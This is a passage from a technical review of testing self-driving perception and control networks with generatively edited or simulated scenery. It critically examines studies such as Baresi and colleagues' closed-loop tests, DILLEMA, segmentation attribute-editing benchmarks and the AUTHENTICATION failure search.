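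Comparing three sets of images would then locate the cause of the failures:

| Starting image | Method of repainting | What can affect the controller |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA scene | CARLA's paint setting | colour |
| CARLA scene | Qwen-Image-Edit | colour and the editor's side effects |
| generated seed | Qwen-Image-Edit | colour, the editor's side effects and faults in the seed |

The third row is SeFaR's experiment. If the controller accelerated towards green cars about as often in the first row as in the third, the colour itself would be the cause, and the developer would have a clear fault to fix. If it failed only in the second and third rows, the editor would be the likely cause. If it failed only in the third, the cause would be the generated seeds. As in SeFaR, each count should include only scenes in which the controller responded correctly to the original colour.

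If the fault proved real, the tester could use the same scripts to investigate the cause. The controller's training data may contain few green cars, which the developer could check by counting them. The controller may also have learned to accelerate when it sees a patch of green, because it was trained to drive off at green lights. To test this, the tester could leave the car red and place a green object beside the road. If the controller then accelerates towards the car, it has probably linked green with driving off.

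Testers could check the lighting failures in a similar way by moving the sun in CARLA, and its catalogue includes trucks. For these features, the editor mainly helps by suggesting what to look for, and a script that tries many paint colours might have found the problem with green without it. SeFaR adds more where CARLA has no suitable setting, as with a new landscape behind the road. Testers cannot confirm those failures by changing a parameter, so they have to rely on control edits and on people examining the images.

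## Driving in closed loop through generated scenery

The leftmost-lane failures in SeFaR may come from a slight drift to the left, and tests on separate images can't show whether the controller would correct such a drift once the car began to move. Baresi and colleagues let the network drive in a simulator, which computes the car's motion, and their method changes only the camera images.

Each step of a drive has four parts:

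1. The simulator renders the camera image and pauses.
2. A generative network repaints the image, for example as a desert.
3. A validator compares the road in the two images. The repainted image goes to the driving network only if the road has kept its shape.
4. The driving network outputs its commands, and the simulator moves the car along the original road.

The simulator records the car's position, so it can detect exactly when the car leaves its lane or hits something, and the tester doesn't need a correct steering angle for each image. However, a failure counts against the driving network only if the generated image showed the road as it was in the simulator.

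### Three ways of repainting the view

Baresi and colleagues compared editing by instruction, inpainting around a protected road, and inpainting followed by refining the whole image. To refine the inpainted image, they added 50% noise to it and then had the diffusion model remove the noise.

| Method | What holds the road in place | Images the validator accepted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
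| Instruction editing | only the weight given to the original image | 52% | 0.9 s |
| Inpainting | a mask that keeps the road's pixels | 99% | 1.2 s |
| Inpainting with refinement | a map of the original edges | 88% | 2.2 s |

The 99% for inpainting was almost guaranteed, because the method copies the road and the validator checks only the road. The figure doesn't measure whether the rest of the image makes sense.

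The researchers therefore also asked people to rate the realism of 18 accepted images per method from 1 to 5. People rated inpainting with refinement the most realistic, slightly ahead of plain inpainting, and instruction editing the least. Instruction editing also lost its speed advantage because the diffusion model had to redraw nearly half the images. A drive of 2,000 steps took 77 minutes with instruction editing and 53 minutes with inpainting.

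### Comparing the road before and after

The validator uses a score called OC-TSS (One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation), from Lambertenghi and Stocco's *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024). A segmentation network labels every pixel of the original and repainted images as road or background. The score measures how similar the two road masks are, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. In one example from Baresi and colleagues, a straight road that stayed straight after repainting scored 0.983, and one that bent to the left scored 0.732.

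To choose a threshold, they sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared the scores within and between these groups. They settled on 0.9, which they consider strict. At that threshold, the validator discards some good images but lets fewer bad ones through.

They then showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road was the same in both. The validator had accepted half of these pairs and rejected the other half. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

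| | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The reported false-positive rate of 3% is the 3 wrongly accepted pairs divided by all 87. For a tester who wants to know how many accepted images are bad, the relevant rate is 6%, because the validator accepted 51 pairs. It accepted 13% of the 23 pairs with a changed road. All these figures exclude another 21 pairs on which people couldn't agree, and those were probably the hardest to judge.

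People also saw no change in the road in 16 of the 36 pairs that the validator rejected. If that share holds for instruction editing alone, about 70% of its images were usable, rather than 52%. Discarding good images wastes time, and it also removes some of the best tests if the segmentation network and the driving network do poorly on the same images.

The mask shows the road's outline but not what is on the road, so the score may hardly change if the generator erases the centre line or paints a shadow across the lane. Lambertenghi and Stocco found only moderate correlations, from 0.31 to 0.44, between OC-TSS and a lane-keeping network's steering error, so the score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in that error.

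### Training a fast network to imitate a slow one

Diffusion models are slow and repaint each frame differently, so Baresi and colleagues used distillation, training smaller networks called CycleGANs to imitate them. A CycleGAN learns to preserve an image's content by translating it into another style and back, as UNIT does in DeepRoad.

A separate CycleGAN was trained for each combination of condition and method, 27 in total, each on 2,000 images generated by the diffusion model. A CycleGAN trained only on deserts can't switch to a forest halfway through a drive. It also always gives the same output for the same image, so two nearly identical frames should come out looking much alike. These are good reasons to expect coherent drives, but the evaluation doesn't measure coherence between frames.

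The student takes 12 milliseconds per image, and a drive with it takes 16.0 minutes instead of 15.7. This increase of 2% is small partly because the set-up was already slow, at almost half a second per step. The figure also excludes training time. Training 36 CycleGANs, including those for a later experiment in CARLA, took more than 150 hours of GPU time, or over four hours each. A student saves between 37 and 61 minutes per drive, so it has to be used for at least four to seven drives before the time saved exceeds the time spent training it.

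Distillation also removes the guarantee that the road stays unchanged. Inpainting leaves the road's pixels alone, but the student repaints the whole frame and only imitates images in which the road was preserved. The human judges saw images from the diffusion models, not the student images used to test the driving networks. The validator still checks the student's output during a drive, but the acceptance rates in the first table don't apply to that output. Pasting the simulator's road back into each repainted frame would easily restore the guarantee, although the road would then keep its original lighting.

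### How a steering error grows or dies away

Suppose a car on a straight road is a distance $y$ from the middle of its lane and points at an angle $\psi$ to it. Its speed is $v$, its wheelbase is $L$, and its front wheels are turned by $\delta$. For small angles,

$$\dot y=v\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=\frac{v}{L}\,\delta$$

If the network holds the wheels off by a constant error $e$ and never corrects it, the car moves sideways by

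$$y=\frac{v^2}{2L}\,e\,t^2$$

At 30 km/h with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a constant steering error of one degree moves the car 0.2 metres sideways after one second, 0.9 metres after two and almost 2 metres after three.

A working controller steers back when the car is off centre. If its steering angle is $\delta=e-k_y y-k_\psi\psi$, where $e$ is a constant steering error, $y$ is the offset from the centre, $\psi$ is the heading error and both gains are positive, the car settles at $y=e/k_y$. With an error of one degree and a correction of four degrees per metre, it settles 25 centimetres off centre. If the error lasts only one frame, the offset it causes decays to zero.

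New scenery can both add to the error $e$ and weaken the correction $k_y$. If the correction falls from four degrees per metre to one, the same error takes the car a metre off centre. From there, the camera views the road at an angle that may be rare in the training data, so the correction may weaken further. An open-loop test on images from the middle of the lane can measure $e$ but not $k_y$.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares open-loop and closed-loop tests of three Udacity networks in 90 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane. The two tests disagreed in 45.5% to 63.3% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop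 one. The other two were borderline cases on short roads, where the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

Part of this disagreement may come from the open-loop test's generous limit, an average error of 2.5 degrees. The researchers estimated that such an error moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This holds for a car travelling straight at 2.5 degrees to the lane. If the front wheels are off by 2.5 degrees, however, the car keeps turning, and the formula above gives about 4 metres. A stricter limit would have failed more networks in the open-loop test and brought the results of the two tests closer together.

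*Mind the Gap!* (2021) also treats average prediction error as a poor guide to driving, because nobody can foresee which small errors will combine into a failure. But Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that open-loop prediction errors did match driving failures when they looked at the stretch just before the failure and had similar-looking images with accurate labels. A tester therefore has to know where the car will fail before using this method.

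### 600 failures, mostly on the least realistic pictures

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in Udacity's simulator. Three of them, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, are convolutional, and the fourth is a vision transformer, which compares all parts of the image with one another. They counted leaving the lane or hitting an obstacle as a failure.

They began with 52 conditions and chose nine according to how unfamiliar each would be to the driving networks. To measure this, they trained another network to compress and reconstruct those networks' training images. The worse it reconstructed a new image, the less familiar they judged that image to be. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were the most familiar, followed by autumn, desert and winter scenes. Dust storm, forest and night scenes were the least familiar.

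Four networks, three methods and nine conditions make 108 drives, which produced 600 failures in total, 519 departures from the lane and 81 collisions. Each cell in this table adds up 12 drives:

| Method | Most familiar | In between | Least familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

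The simulator's own conditions, which include night, rain, snow and fog, produced 31 failures. The claim of "20 times more" compares this total with the total for the generated scenery, without adjusting for the number of drives. The generated scenery had 108 drives, but Baresi and colleagues don't give the number for the baseline. If each network drove once in each of four built-in conditions, the baseline would be 16 drives with 1.9 failures each, compared with 5.6 for the generated scenery, a ratio of about 3. For the two inpainting methods alone, with 2.6 or 2.7 failures per drive, the ratio would be about 1.4.

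A drive also continues after a failure, so one weakness can be counted many times. Epoch left its lane 70 times in three drives with instruction editing. The share of the track's 40 sectors in which a network failed is less sensitive to this repetition. The simulator's own conditions exposed failures in at most 17.5% of the sectors for any network, while the generated conditions exposed them in up to 87.5%. Some of these failures occurred on stretches of road where the built-in conditions had exposed none, which is the best evidence that the method adds to the simulator's own tests.

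More than two thirds of the failures come from instruction editing, the method that produces the least realistic pictures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism may mislead the networks, and they also found that these pictures were the furthest from the training data. Both explanations weaken the case for retraining a network because of these failures, since a car will never encounter such unrealistic scenery on a real road.

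The vision transformer's failures depended much less on how the pictures were made than those of the three convolutional networks. The transformer failed 49 times with instruction editing and 33 and 46 times with the two inpainting methods, whereas the convolutional networks together failed 362, 64 and 46 times. A peculiarity of one generator is therefore a less likely cause of the transformer's failures.

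Retraining provides some evidence that the generated pictures revealed real weaknesses. After training on a mixture of original and generated images, the networks misbehaved 35.2% less on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 81.7% less in fog. The simulator's renderer produced these conditions, so the networks hadn't just learned the generator's style. But they had also trained for up to 50 extra rounds, and the study has no comparison with networks that trained for as long on the original images alone.

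### Red lights and pedestrians in CARLA

Keeping the road unchanged is nearly enough on Udacity's track, but in a town, inpainting around a road mask could remove a pedestrian from the pavement or turn a traffic light into a tree, and the road would still score 1.

For the CARLA experiment, Baresi and colleagues therefore protected pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well. When they generated the student's training images, the inpainting mask left all these pixels unchanged. The validator calculated a separate OC-TSS for each class and accepted an image only if every class reached 0.9. Separate scores matter because a traffic light covers so few pixels that losing it would hardly affect a score for the whole image.

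The system under test was InterFuser, which combines three camera views with lidar (distance measurements made with a laser) and had one of the highest scores on CARLA's public leaderboard. It drove ten scenarios in Town 5, once with CARLA's default sunny weather and then with the same nine generated conditions as before:

| | CARLA's own images | Generated scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 84.26 | 69.70 |
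| Route completed | 84.26% | 77.56% |
| Red lights run | 0 | 25 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0 | 3 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0 | 0 |

InterFuser didn't complete every route even on CARLA's own images, because other cars sometimes blocked a junction.

The zeros in the middle column come from far fewer drives than the numbers beside them. If InterFuser drove each scenario once per condition, there were 90 drives in the generated scenery and ten in the baseline. At the rates seen in the generated scenery, ten drives would produce about three red-light violations and 0.3 collisions. The absence of red-light violations in the baseline therefore suggests a real difference. The absence of collisions would be expected even if the scenery had no effect, especially since Bulat and colleagues found that CARLA drives vary from one run to the next.

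The student repaints the whole frame, including the traffic lights, and may dull a red lamp or change its colour. The validator would still accept the picture, because a mask that labels pixels as "traffic light" is the same for red and green. InterFuser would then drive on, and CARLA would record a violation even though the light in the picture was no longer clearly red. Red lights account for 25 of the 28 violations, so this is worth checking. A tester could compare the lamp's colour before and after repainting, or paste the original lamp back in.

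The lidar data came straight from CARLA. Baresi and colleagues argue that the data remain consistent with the repainted images because the road, vehicles and people stay in place. This is true of those objects but not of the background, where the lidar may measure a wall while the camera image shows open desert. Some of InterFuser's errors could come from this mismatch. Running it on the repainted images without lidar would be a different test, since the system needs both inputs.

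The student was again acceptably fast, increasing the time for one controlled route by 20%, from 16.6 to 19.9 minutes. With the diffusion models, the same route took between 2.5 and almost 8 hours.

### Snow without slippery roads

Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of the generated conditions because repainting an image doesn't change the tyres' grip. However, they kept "winter", and an image generator prompted for winter may well add snow.

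Because CARLA computes the car's motion separately from the picture, a tester could give the camera a snowy view and also lower the tyres' friction in the physics engine, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues did for rain. The car could then skid when the network steers too sharply. A network that drives well on a snowy picture but badly on a slippery road would have a different fault from one that can't find the road under the snow. The tester would still have to choose a realistic friction value, and the simulator would treat the snow as a uniform film with no ruts or drifts.

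### Simulators that generate or edit the whole sensor stream

Other simulators hand more of the scene to a learned model, and some of them start from recordings of real streets.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the method described above. The researchers recorded a drive along a 450-metre residential street in Munich and rebuilt it in CARLA, taking the road from a public map and the parked cars from the recording. CARLA computes the motion, and Gaussian splatting produces the images. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and can show the scene from positions slightly off the original path.

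DAVE-2 drove the real street three times at 20 km/h without a failure. In simulation, it failed all three runs on CARLA's own images of the rebuilt street, after about a fifth of the route, but completed all three on the Gaussian splatting images. The physics was the same in both simulations, so the look of CARLA's images caused the failures. A tester who had only those images would have reported a fault that didn't appear on the road. The simulated car still spent 67% of its time outside the corridor of the real drives, by half a metre on average, and three runs on one street are a small sample.

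Gaussian splatting reproduces the weather on the day of the recording and can't easily change it. *SceneCrafter* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) edits the images recorded by a car's eight cameras. It can change the weather or the time of day, or add and remove vehicles, in all eight views at once.

To learn such edits, a network needs pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the same moment of traffic in sunshine and in snow. Photographs can't provide such a pair, so Zhu and colleagues used a teacher model to generate both images. They kept the geometry the same by copying the teacher's self-attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences the others, from the first image to the second.

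Removing cars required a different method, because nearly all the recorded streets have cars on them. A second teacher learned to remove noise only from the background. It was never trained to draw vehicles, so it fills the space where a car stood with empty street. Blending the full and empty versions gives pairs with any number of cars. A student then learned from a million pairs of both kinds.

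Eleven people compared SceneCrafter with two other editors and preferred its results in 83.6% of choices for time of day and 85.5% for weather. Zhu and colleagues also measured whether images from neighbouring cameras match where their views overlap. Scenes generated from scratch scored 0.187, almost the same as real images at 0.186. But matching images can still be wrong, for example if the same lane marking disappears from both. The evaluation included no measure like OC-TSS, which compares the road before and after editing, and no network drove through the edited scenes.

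In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that generates both camera images and lidar data. Google DeepMind trained the underlying model, Genie 3, on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further on driving. Engineers can control the simulator with driving inputs, road and traffic layouts, or language prompts. The published examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, and an elephant on the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

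Waymo points out that Gaussian splatting breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the photographs don't show what is there. A generative model can invent the missing parts. They may not match the real street, but a plausible street is probably enough to test how the car handles an elephant. The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that the company gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

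The systems differ in how much they leave to a learned model:

| System | The car's motion | Road and traffic | Camera images | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baresi and colleagues | physics engine | simulator's record | repainted by a learned network | from the simulator (in CARLA) |
| Cam2Sim | physics engine | public map, parked cars detected by a network and corrected by hand | blobs fitted to photographs | none |
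| SceneCrafter | none, edits recorded moments | from the recording, with cars added or removed | edited by a learned network | none |
| Waymo World Model | follows driving inputs, method not published | set by an engineer or generated | generated | generated |

*SymDrive* (2025) describes another approach, used by the simulator DriveArena. A diffusion model generates every image from scratch, but lane lines and boxes around the vehicles determine where things appear.

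The more a system relies on the learned model, the harder it is to establish that a failure occurred. In the Udacity and CARLA experiments, the physics engine detects collisions. Baresi and colleagues argue that simulators with learned physics are poorly suited to testing whole driving systems, because their training data contain hardly any crashes and the model may get the moment of contact wrong. They wrote this before Genie 3, and the training data for a model trained on far more video may include more crashes. Waymo has the recordings needed to test its simulator's accuracy. It could start the simulator from the first seconds of real near misses and hard braking, feed in the commands the car gave, and compare where every vehicle ended up in the simulation with where the sensors had recorded it.

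## Editing street scenes while keeping their labels: tests of detection and segmentation

A perception model doesn't steer, so a tester can evaluate it without letting it drive. If the seed image already has correct boxes or pixel labels and the edit only repaints a car, the tester can score the network's output on the edited image against the old label. For pixel labels, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the label divided by their combined area. Lambertenghi and colleagues used it for SegFormer. The average over all classes is the mean IoU. Unlike the comparison rule, this oracle detects when a network misses the same car in both versions. But it requires a much more exact edit, because every pixel of the old label must still be correct.

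### A parked car that the label lacks

Suppose the seed image shows one car that covers 30,000 pixels. The tester asks for snow, and the generator also paints a parked car of 20,000 pixels on empty road. A network that labels every pixel of the new image correctly assigns 50,000 pixels to "vehicle". The old label marks only 30,000 of them, so the network's IoU for vehicles is 30,000/50,000, or 0.6. A network that misses the parked car but labels everything else correctly scores 1. In a detection test, the first network would draw two correct boxes, and the tester would count one as a false alarm.

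Conversely, if an edit erases a pedestrian but the label remains, a correct network is scored as having missed one. Small shifts also matter, especially for distant objects, which look smaller in the image. If the generator moves a car that is 100 pixels wide by 10 pixels to the side, the intersection over union of the old and new outlines is about 0.82. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide, the same shift reduces it to 0.33.

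Testers can discard damaged images or make new labels. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study of camouflaged vehicles, does both. It removes images with invented vehicles or badly altered outlines, and uses another detector to draw new boxes. A test scored against such boxes would measure whether two detectors agree, so a car that both overlook would not count as an error.

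### DILLEMA: changing the caption, then the picture

*DILLEMA* (2025), by Baresi, Hu and colleagues, automates the choice of edits as well as the editing. Its method has five steps:

1. A captioning model describes the seed image, for example as a foggy, dark street with a grey car.
2. A language model receives the caption and the network's task, and picks out words that could change without changing the correct answer. Here these are "grey car", "foggy" and "dark".
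3. The language model proposes alternatives, such as a white car, snow and bright light.
4. It writes a new caption with some of these alternatives.
5. A diffusion model generates a new image from that caption and a map of the edges in the seed image.

The language model rewrites the whole caption because swapping single words can produce nonsense. For example, replacing "tundra" with "desert" could leave a desert covered in snow. The method needs no list of features from an expert and, unlike DeepRoad, no training for each kind of weather.

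The last step is the most likely to make the label wrong. The diffusion model redraws the entire scene from the edges and the caption, so it may turn an object the caption leaves out into something else. For example, an upright outline beside the road could become a pedestrian or a post. The seed images came with exact label maps that could have specified the object, but the experiments gave the model only the edges and the caption.

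Those seeds came from SHIFT (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset "collected in the CARLA simulator". It has 2.5 million labelled frames and varies the cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic. CARLA can make these changes with exact labels, and they can be severe. A segmentation network that Sun and colleagues trained in clear weather had a mean IoU of 83.6% on clear days, 54.6% in rain and 42.8% at night. SHIFT does not include snow, so an edit that adds it goes beyond the dataset.

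### What the human check covered

*DILLEMA* generated 10,000 test images from SHIFT and used them to test DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network that the researchers had trained themselves. The network's mean IoU was 85.32% on the original test images and 72.45% on the edited ones.

They also showed 100 of the edited images to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked whether each image had kept its roads, vehicles and pedestrians. Five people judged each image, and a judgement counted only if at least four of them agreed. The table shows these results beside the share of pixels that DeepLabV3 labelled correctly. The counts in the last column are calculated from the reported percentages.

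| Class | Correct pixels, original images | Correct pixels, edited images | Images in which people found the class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 99% | 90% | 92 of 93 |
| Vehicle | 97% | 87% | 24 of 24 |
| Pedestrian | not stated | 34 points lower | 11 of 13 |
| Pavement | 97% | 38% | not checked |

The largest fall is for pavements, which the check didn't cover. An edge map shows where a pavement begins, but the diffusion model could still fill the area with grass or more road. If DeepLabV3 then classified the area correctly, its prediction would count as an error against the old label. Looking at 50 edited pavements would show how much of the 59-point fall is due to DeepLabV3's mistakes rather than outdated labels.

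The fall for pedestrians is also uncertain. Two of the 13 images (about 15%) had lost their pedestrians. If the same share of all pedestrian pixels was lost, this damage explains at most 15 of the 34 points. But with only 13 images, the true share could be from about 2% to 45%, and at the upper end the damage could explain the whole fall.

The results for roads and vehicles are the most convincing, because people confirmed that both were still there after the edit. But a car can still be there with a different outline, and asking people what the edit preserved wouldn't reveal a car that it added. The researchers conclude that their images are valid and realistic, but they report results only for preservation, with no separate score for realism.

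In an experiment with ordinary photographs, where the label is a single word for the main object, people found that 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen images had kept their label. Among images that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong, only 82.7% had. Checking the failures is more useful than checking a random sample, since images with damaged labels tend to end up among the failures.

The two figures are hard to reconcile, however. ResNet18 failed on 53.29% of the edited images. If 17.3% of those failures were invalid images, then at least 9% of all the edited images were invalid. A random sample of 300 should therefore have contained about 28 invalid images, but people found only one. The researchers mention two types of question, so the workers may have judged the two samples by different standards.

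Nobody separately checked the driving failures. A tester could do this by picking regions where the network disagreed with the old label and asking people what those regions now show, without telling them the label or the network's prediction. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), a method for editing driving scenes, automates part of such a check. It crops each edited object and uses a vision-language model to check, for example, which way a car faces or whether a removed object is still visible.

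### Better scores after retraining

The researchers then retrained DeepLabV3 on data that included edited images. Its mean IoU rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on the edited images and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals. They report a rise from 38% to 62% for pedestrians, but they had earlier given 38% as the figure for pavements. Both could be correct if the pedestrian figure was 72% before any editing, but one may be a mistake.

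The gain on edited images is weak evidence that the network improved. In the experiment with photographs, the researchers added the generated test cases to the training data. If they did the same with SHIFT, the network was tested on images it had trained on. It could also have learned the generator's errors. If the generator often turns pavements into grass, training with the old labels teaches the network to label that grass as pavement.

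The gain on the original images is more persuasive because CARLA's labels for them are exact. But retraining also gave the network more images, so a fair control would add the same number of unedited SHIFT frames.

### Which attributes hurt segmentation most

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024) used the label to limit the edit in *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*. In a diffusion model, attention weights determine how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the image. These weights are imprecise, so "violet" can tint the background as well as the car. Before the model converts scores into weights, the method sets the scores for everything outside the object to $-\infty$. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the word has no influence there. The model also receives features from the original picture and the label map. The researchers manually discarded images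 with noticeable errors.

They edited photographs from Pascal VOC, a general collection in which most pictures show one prominent object, and tested 11 segmentation models. The table shows the average drop in mean IoU, in percentage points, from a baseline of 86.21%, which was measured on the same photographs after the pipeline had regenerated them without edits.

| Attribute | Fall in mean IoU |
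|---|---|
| Object colour | violet 9.7, pink 8.3, multicoloured 12.0 |
| Object material | metal 18.7, stone 19.5, wood 19.7, paper 31.2 |
| Object pattern | dotted 9.0, striped 8.0 |
| Image style | painting 7.3, snow 8.1, sketch 56.5 |

Turning images into sketches reduced performance the most, but a car's camera never records such images. Among the changes to objects, changing the material reduced it most, and Yin and colleagues suspect that the models depend heavily on surface texture. Changing an object to wood sometimes also turned it brown, but the colour changes lowered performance by at most 12 points, so colour is unlikely to explain the whole effect of material. The method also had difficulty editing people, which seriously limits its use for testing pedestrian detection.

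A follow-up, *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on Pascal VOC and on COCO, which has more classes. It also scored the models on the untouched photographs, which shows how much regeneration alone lowers their scores. SeFaR lacks this kind of control edit.

| Images | Pascal VOC, mean IoU | COCO, mean IoU |
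|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Regenerated without a change | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| New object colour | 80.5% | 41.9% |
| New object material | 60.0% | 39.2% |
| New weather | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| New image style | 76.2% | 35.6% |

The effect of regeneration, which Yin and colleagues call negligible, is negligible beside the effect of material on Pascal VOC, but it accounts for almost a third of the fall in performance from the original photographs to those with a new colour. Their conclusion that all models are most vulnerable to changes of material fits their averages for Pascal VOC, but on COCO both weather and style did more damage. This may be because weather changes the whole picture, while a new material changes one object among many.

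The follow-up deals with damaged labels by filtering individual pixels. It uses a segmentation model trained on real images to calculate a loss for each pixel, which is high when the model's prediction disagrees with the original label. Pixels whose loss is more than twice or less than half the average for their class don't count towards the score. This would remove most of the invented parked car from the earlier example, since the model would predict "vehicle" where the label is "road". But it would also remove real road that the model misclassified as a wall because of snow. The filter therefore hides weaknesses that the tested network shares with the filtering model.

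The follow-up also provides better evidence on retraining, because it includes a test on real photographs of bad weather. The researchers trained SegFormer on ordinary street scenes plus generated versions with fog, rain, snow and night. Adding the generated images raised its average mean IoU on the real photographs from 47.04% to 51.04%, with gains in all four conditions, but lowered its mean IoU on ordinary street scenes from 67.90% to 63.48%. A developer would have to weigh the gain in bad weather against the loss in normal conditions.

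### Painting pedestrians into Cityscapes

Some tests add an object that the seed doesn't contain, so the seed's label no longer matches the edited image. In *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios*, Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues added pedestrians to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. Their software picks a free spot on the road or pavement, and a diffusion model paints a person there. A prompt sets the person's age, gender, skin colour, shirt colour and whether they walk or run, and a stick figure sets the pose.

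The diffusion model's images often failed to match part of the prompt or contained no person. The researchers therefore used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to classify all five attributes in each image. They kept the 649 of 1,439 images in which every attribute matched the prompt. In a human check of a tenth of the images from before and after filtering, 69.23% of the unfiltered images and 87.5% of the filtered ones matched the prompt.

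CLIP also converts the prompt into the numbers that guide the diffusion model, so the generator and the filter may make the same mistakes. The filter also changed the mix of pedestrians. CLIP recognised only 5% of the shirts that were meant to be brown, about 10 out of 195. Hardly any pedestrians in brown shirts can have remained, whether because the generator failed to paint the shirts brown or because CLIP failed to recognise them. A tester who used the filtered images could easily conclude that brown clothing causes no problems. RBT4DNN's precondition classifiers could bias its tests in the same way if they rejected some kinds of valid scene more often than others.

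Gannamaneni and colleagues made no new label maps, so they judged three segmentation networks by eye and couldn't count the errors. The strongest network handled the added pedestrians without difficulty, while an older one and a less thoroughly trained one produced patchy outlines. These errors are more worrying because all the pedestrians were in plain view ahead of the car.

Other researchers have tried to produce the label together with the object. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) chooses a class and a box for each new object, then uses a small extra network to outline what the diffusion model generated. If the object is smaller than planned, the box shrinks to fit. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025), which adds aircraft to pictures of the sky, found that a diffusion model's objects looked good but their boxes were inaccurate.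 An older kind of generator filled the planned outline completely, but its colours were worse.

A tester can also start with the label map and generate the whole image from it. *AtteConDA* (2026) describes two methods for driving scenes that work this way, DGInStyle and SynDiff-AD. The labels are correct only if the generated image matches the map. Yin and colleagues found that another such method, GenVal, had altered the layout of the street.

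### AUTHENTICATION: searching for scenery that defeats a detector

The methods so far choose an edit without knowing how the network will respond. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, used the response to guide the image generator. Their method, AUTHENTICATION, cuts out the car, keeps its pixels, and has a diffusion model repaint everything around it according to a prompt such as a foggy autumn scene. At each step of the generation, it adjusts the noise $\epsilon$:

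$$\epsilon_{\text{optimized}}=\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{od}}}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}$$

Here $z_t$ is the diffusion model's internal representation of the unfinished image, and $\mathcal L_{\text{od}}$ is the object detector's loss, which is higher when the detector does worse. The two derivatives are used to find a change to the noise that would raise this loss, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The method therefore needs access to the detector's internal calculations, as do many attacks that produce adversarial examples.

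Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated images made the detector fail, but they don't say how many images they tested. The rate equals 5 out of 76, and their comparison of image similarity uses 76 pictures generated from one seed photograph of a car. If the rate comes from those pictures, its uncertainty range is about 2% to 15%, and it applies to only one car.

The rate also depends on the search. To take invented numbers, a detector that fails on 1% of randomly generated backgrounds might fail on 6% of those found by a search with a small $\alpha$, and on 60% with a larger $\alpha$. A low rate could mean that the detector is robust or that the search is weak, so the lower rate here (6.58%, against 39.7% in SeFaR) doesn't show that this detector is more reliable than SeFaR's controller. With random edits, by contrast, the failure rate estimates how often the detector fails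 on the scenes that a given generator and set of prompts produce.

Zarei and colleagues don't report a run with the same car, prompts and diffusion model but with the search turned off ($\alpha=0$). Without that comparison, the study doesn't show how many of the failures the search added.

Label damage casts more doubt on some kinds of failure than others. A missed car is fairly clearly the detector's failure, because the method left the car's pixels alone. But if the detector reports an object that wasn't in the seed, the diffusion model may have painted it. The researchers examined 81 failing car images and found 46 missed detections, 27 supposed hallucinations and 24 wrong classes, with some overlap. They also mention that some images contained unnatural objects or text. Someone would have to look at the 27 supposed hallucinations to decide which were the detector's mistakes.

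There is some evidence that the missed cars are not just the result of a fragile pattern in the noise. The detector still failed after the researchers changed the car's colour or the season, and in video clips made from failing images, though they don't say how often. Running the same images through a detector that wasn't used in the search would be a further check.

Zarei and colleagues noticed that failing images often had low contrast, obstructed views or autumn leaves, while bright green foliage was common in the other images. The search can't establish that any of these caused the failures, because it changed the whole background at once. To test each suspected cause, a tester could generate random backgrounds with and without it, with the search off, and compare how often the detector misses the car.

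## Whether a generated image tests the same thing as a real one

A detector that misses a car against a repainted background might not miss it on a real street. A tester can investigate this by comparing the network's responses to a real photograph and a synthetic image of the same scene. If the responses agree across many pairs, the tester has some reason to trust the network's responses to synthetic images that have no real counterpart.

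However, a controller can respond the same way to a photograph and its synthetic counterpart for different reasons. It may brake for the car ahead in the photograph, but for a dark patch of road in the synthetic image. A test that moves the car or removes the dark patch would then give different results in the real and synthetic versions.

### Four kinds of agreement

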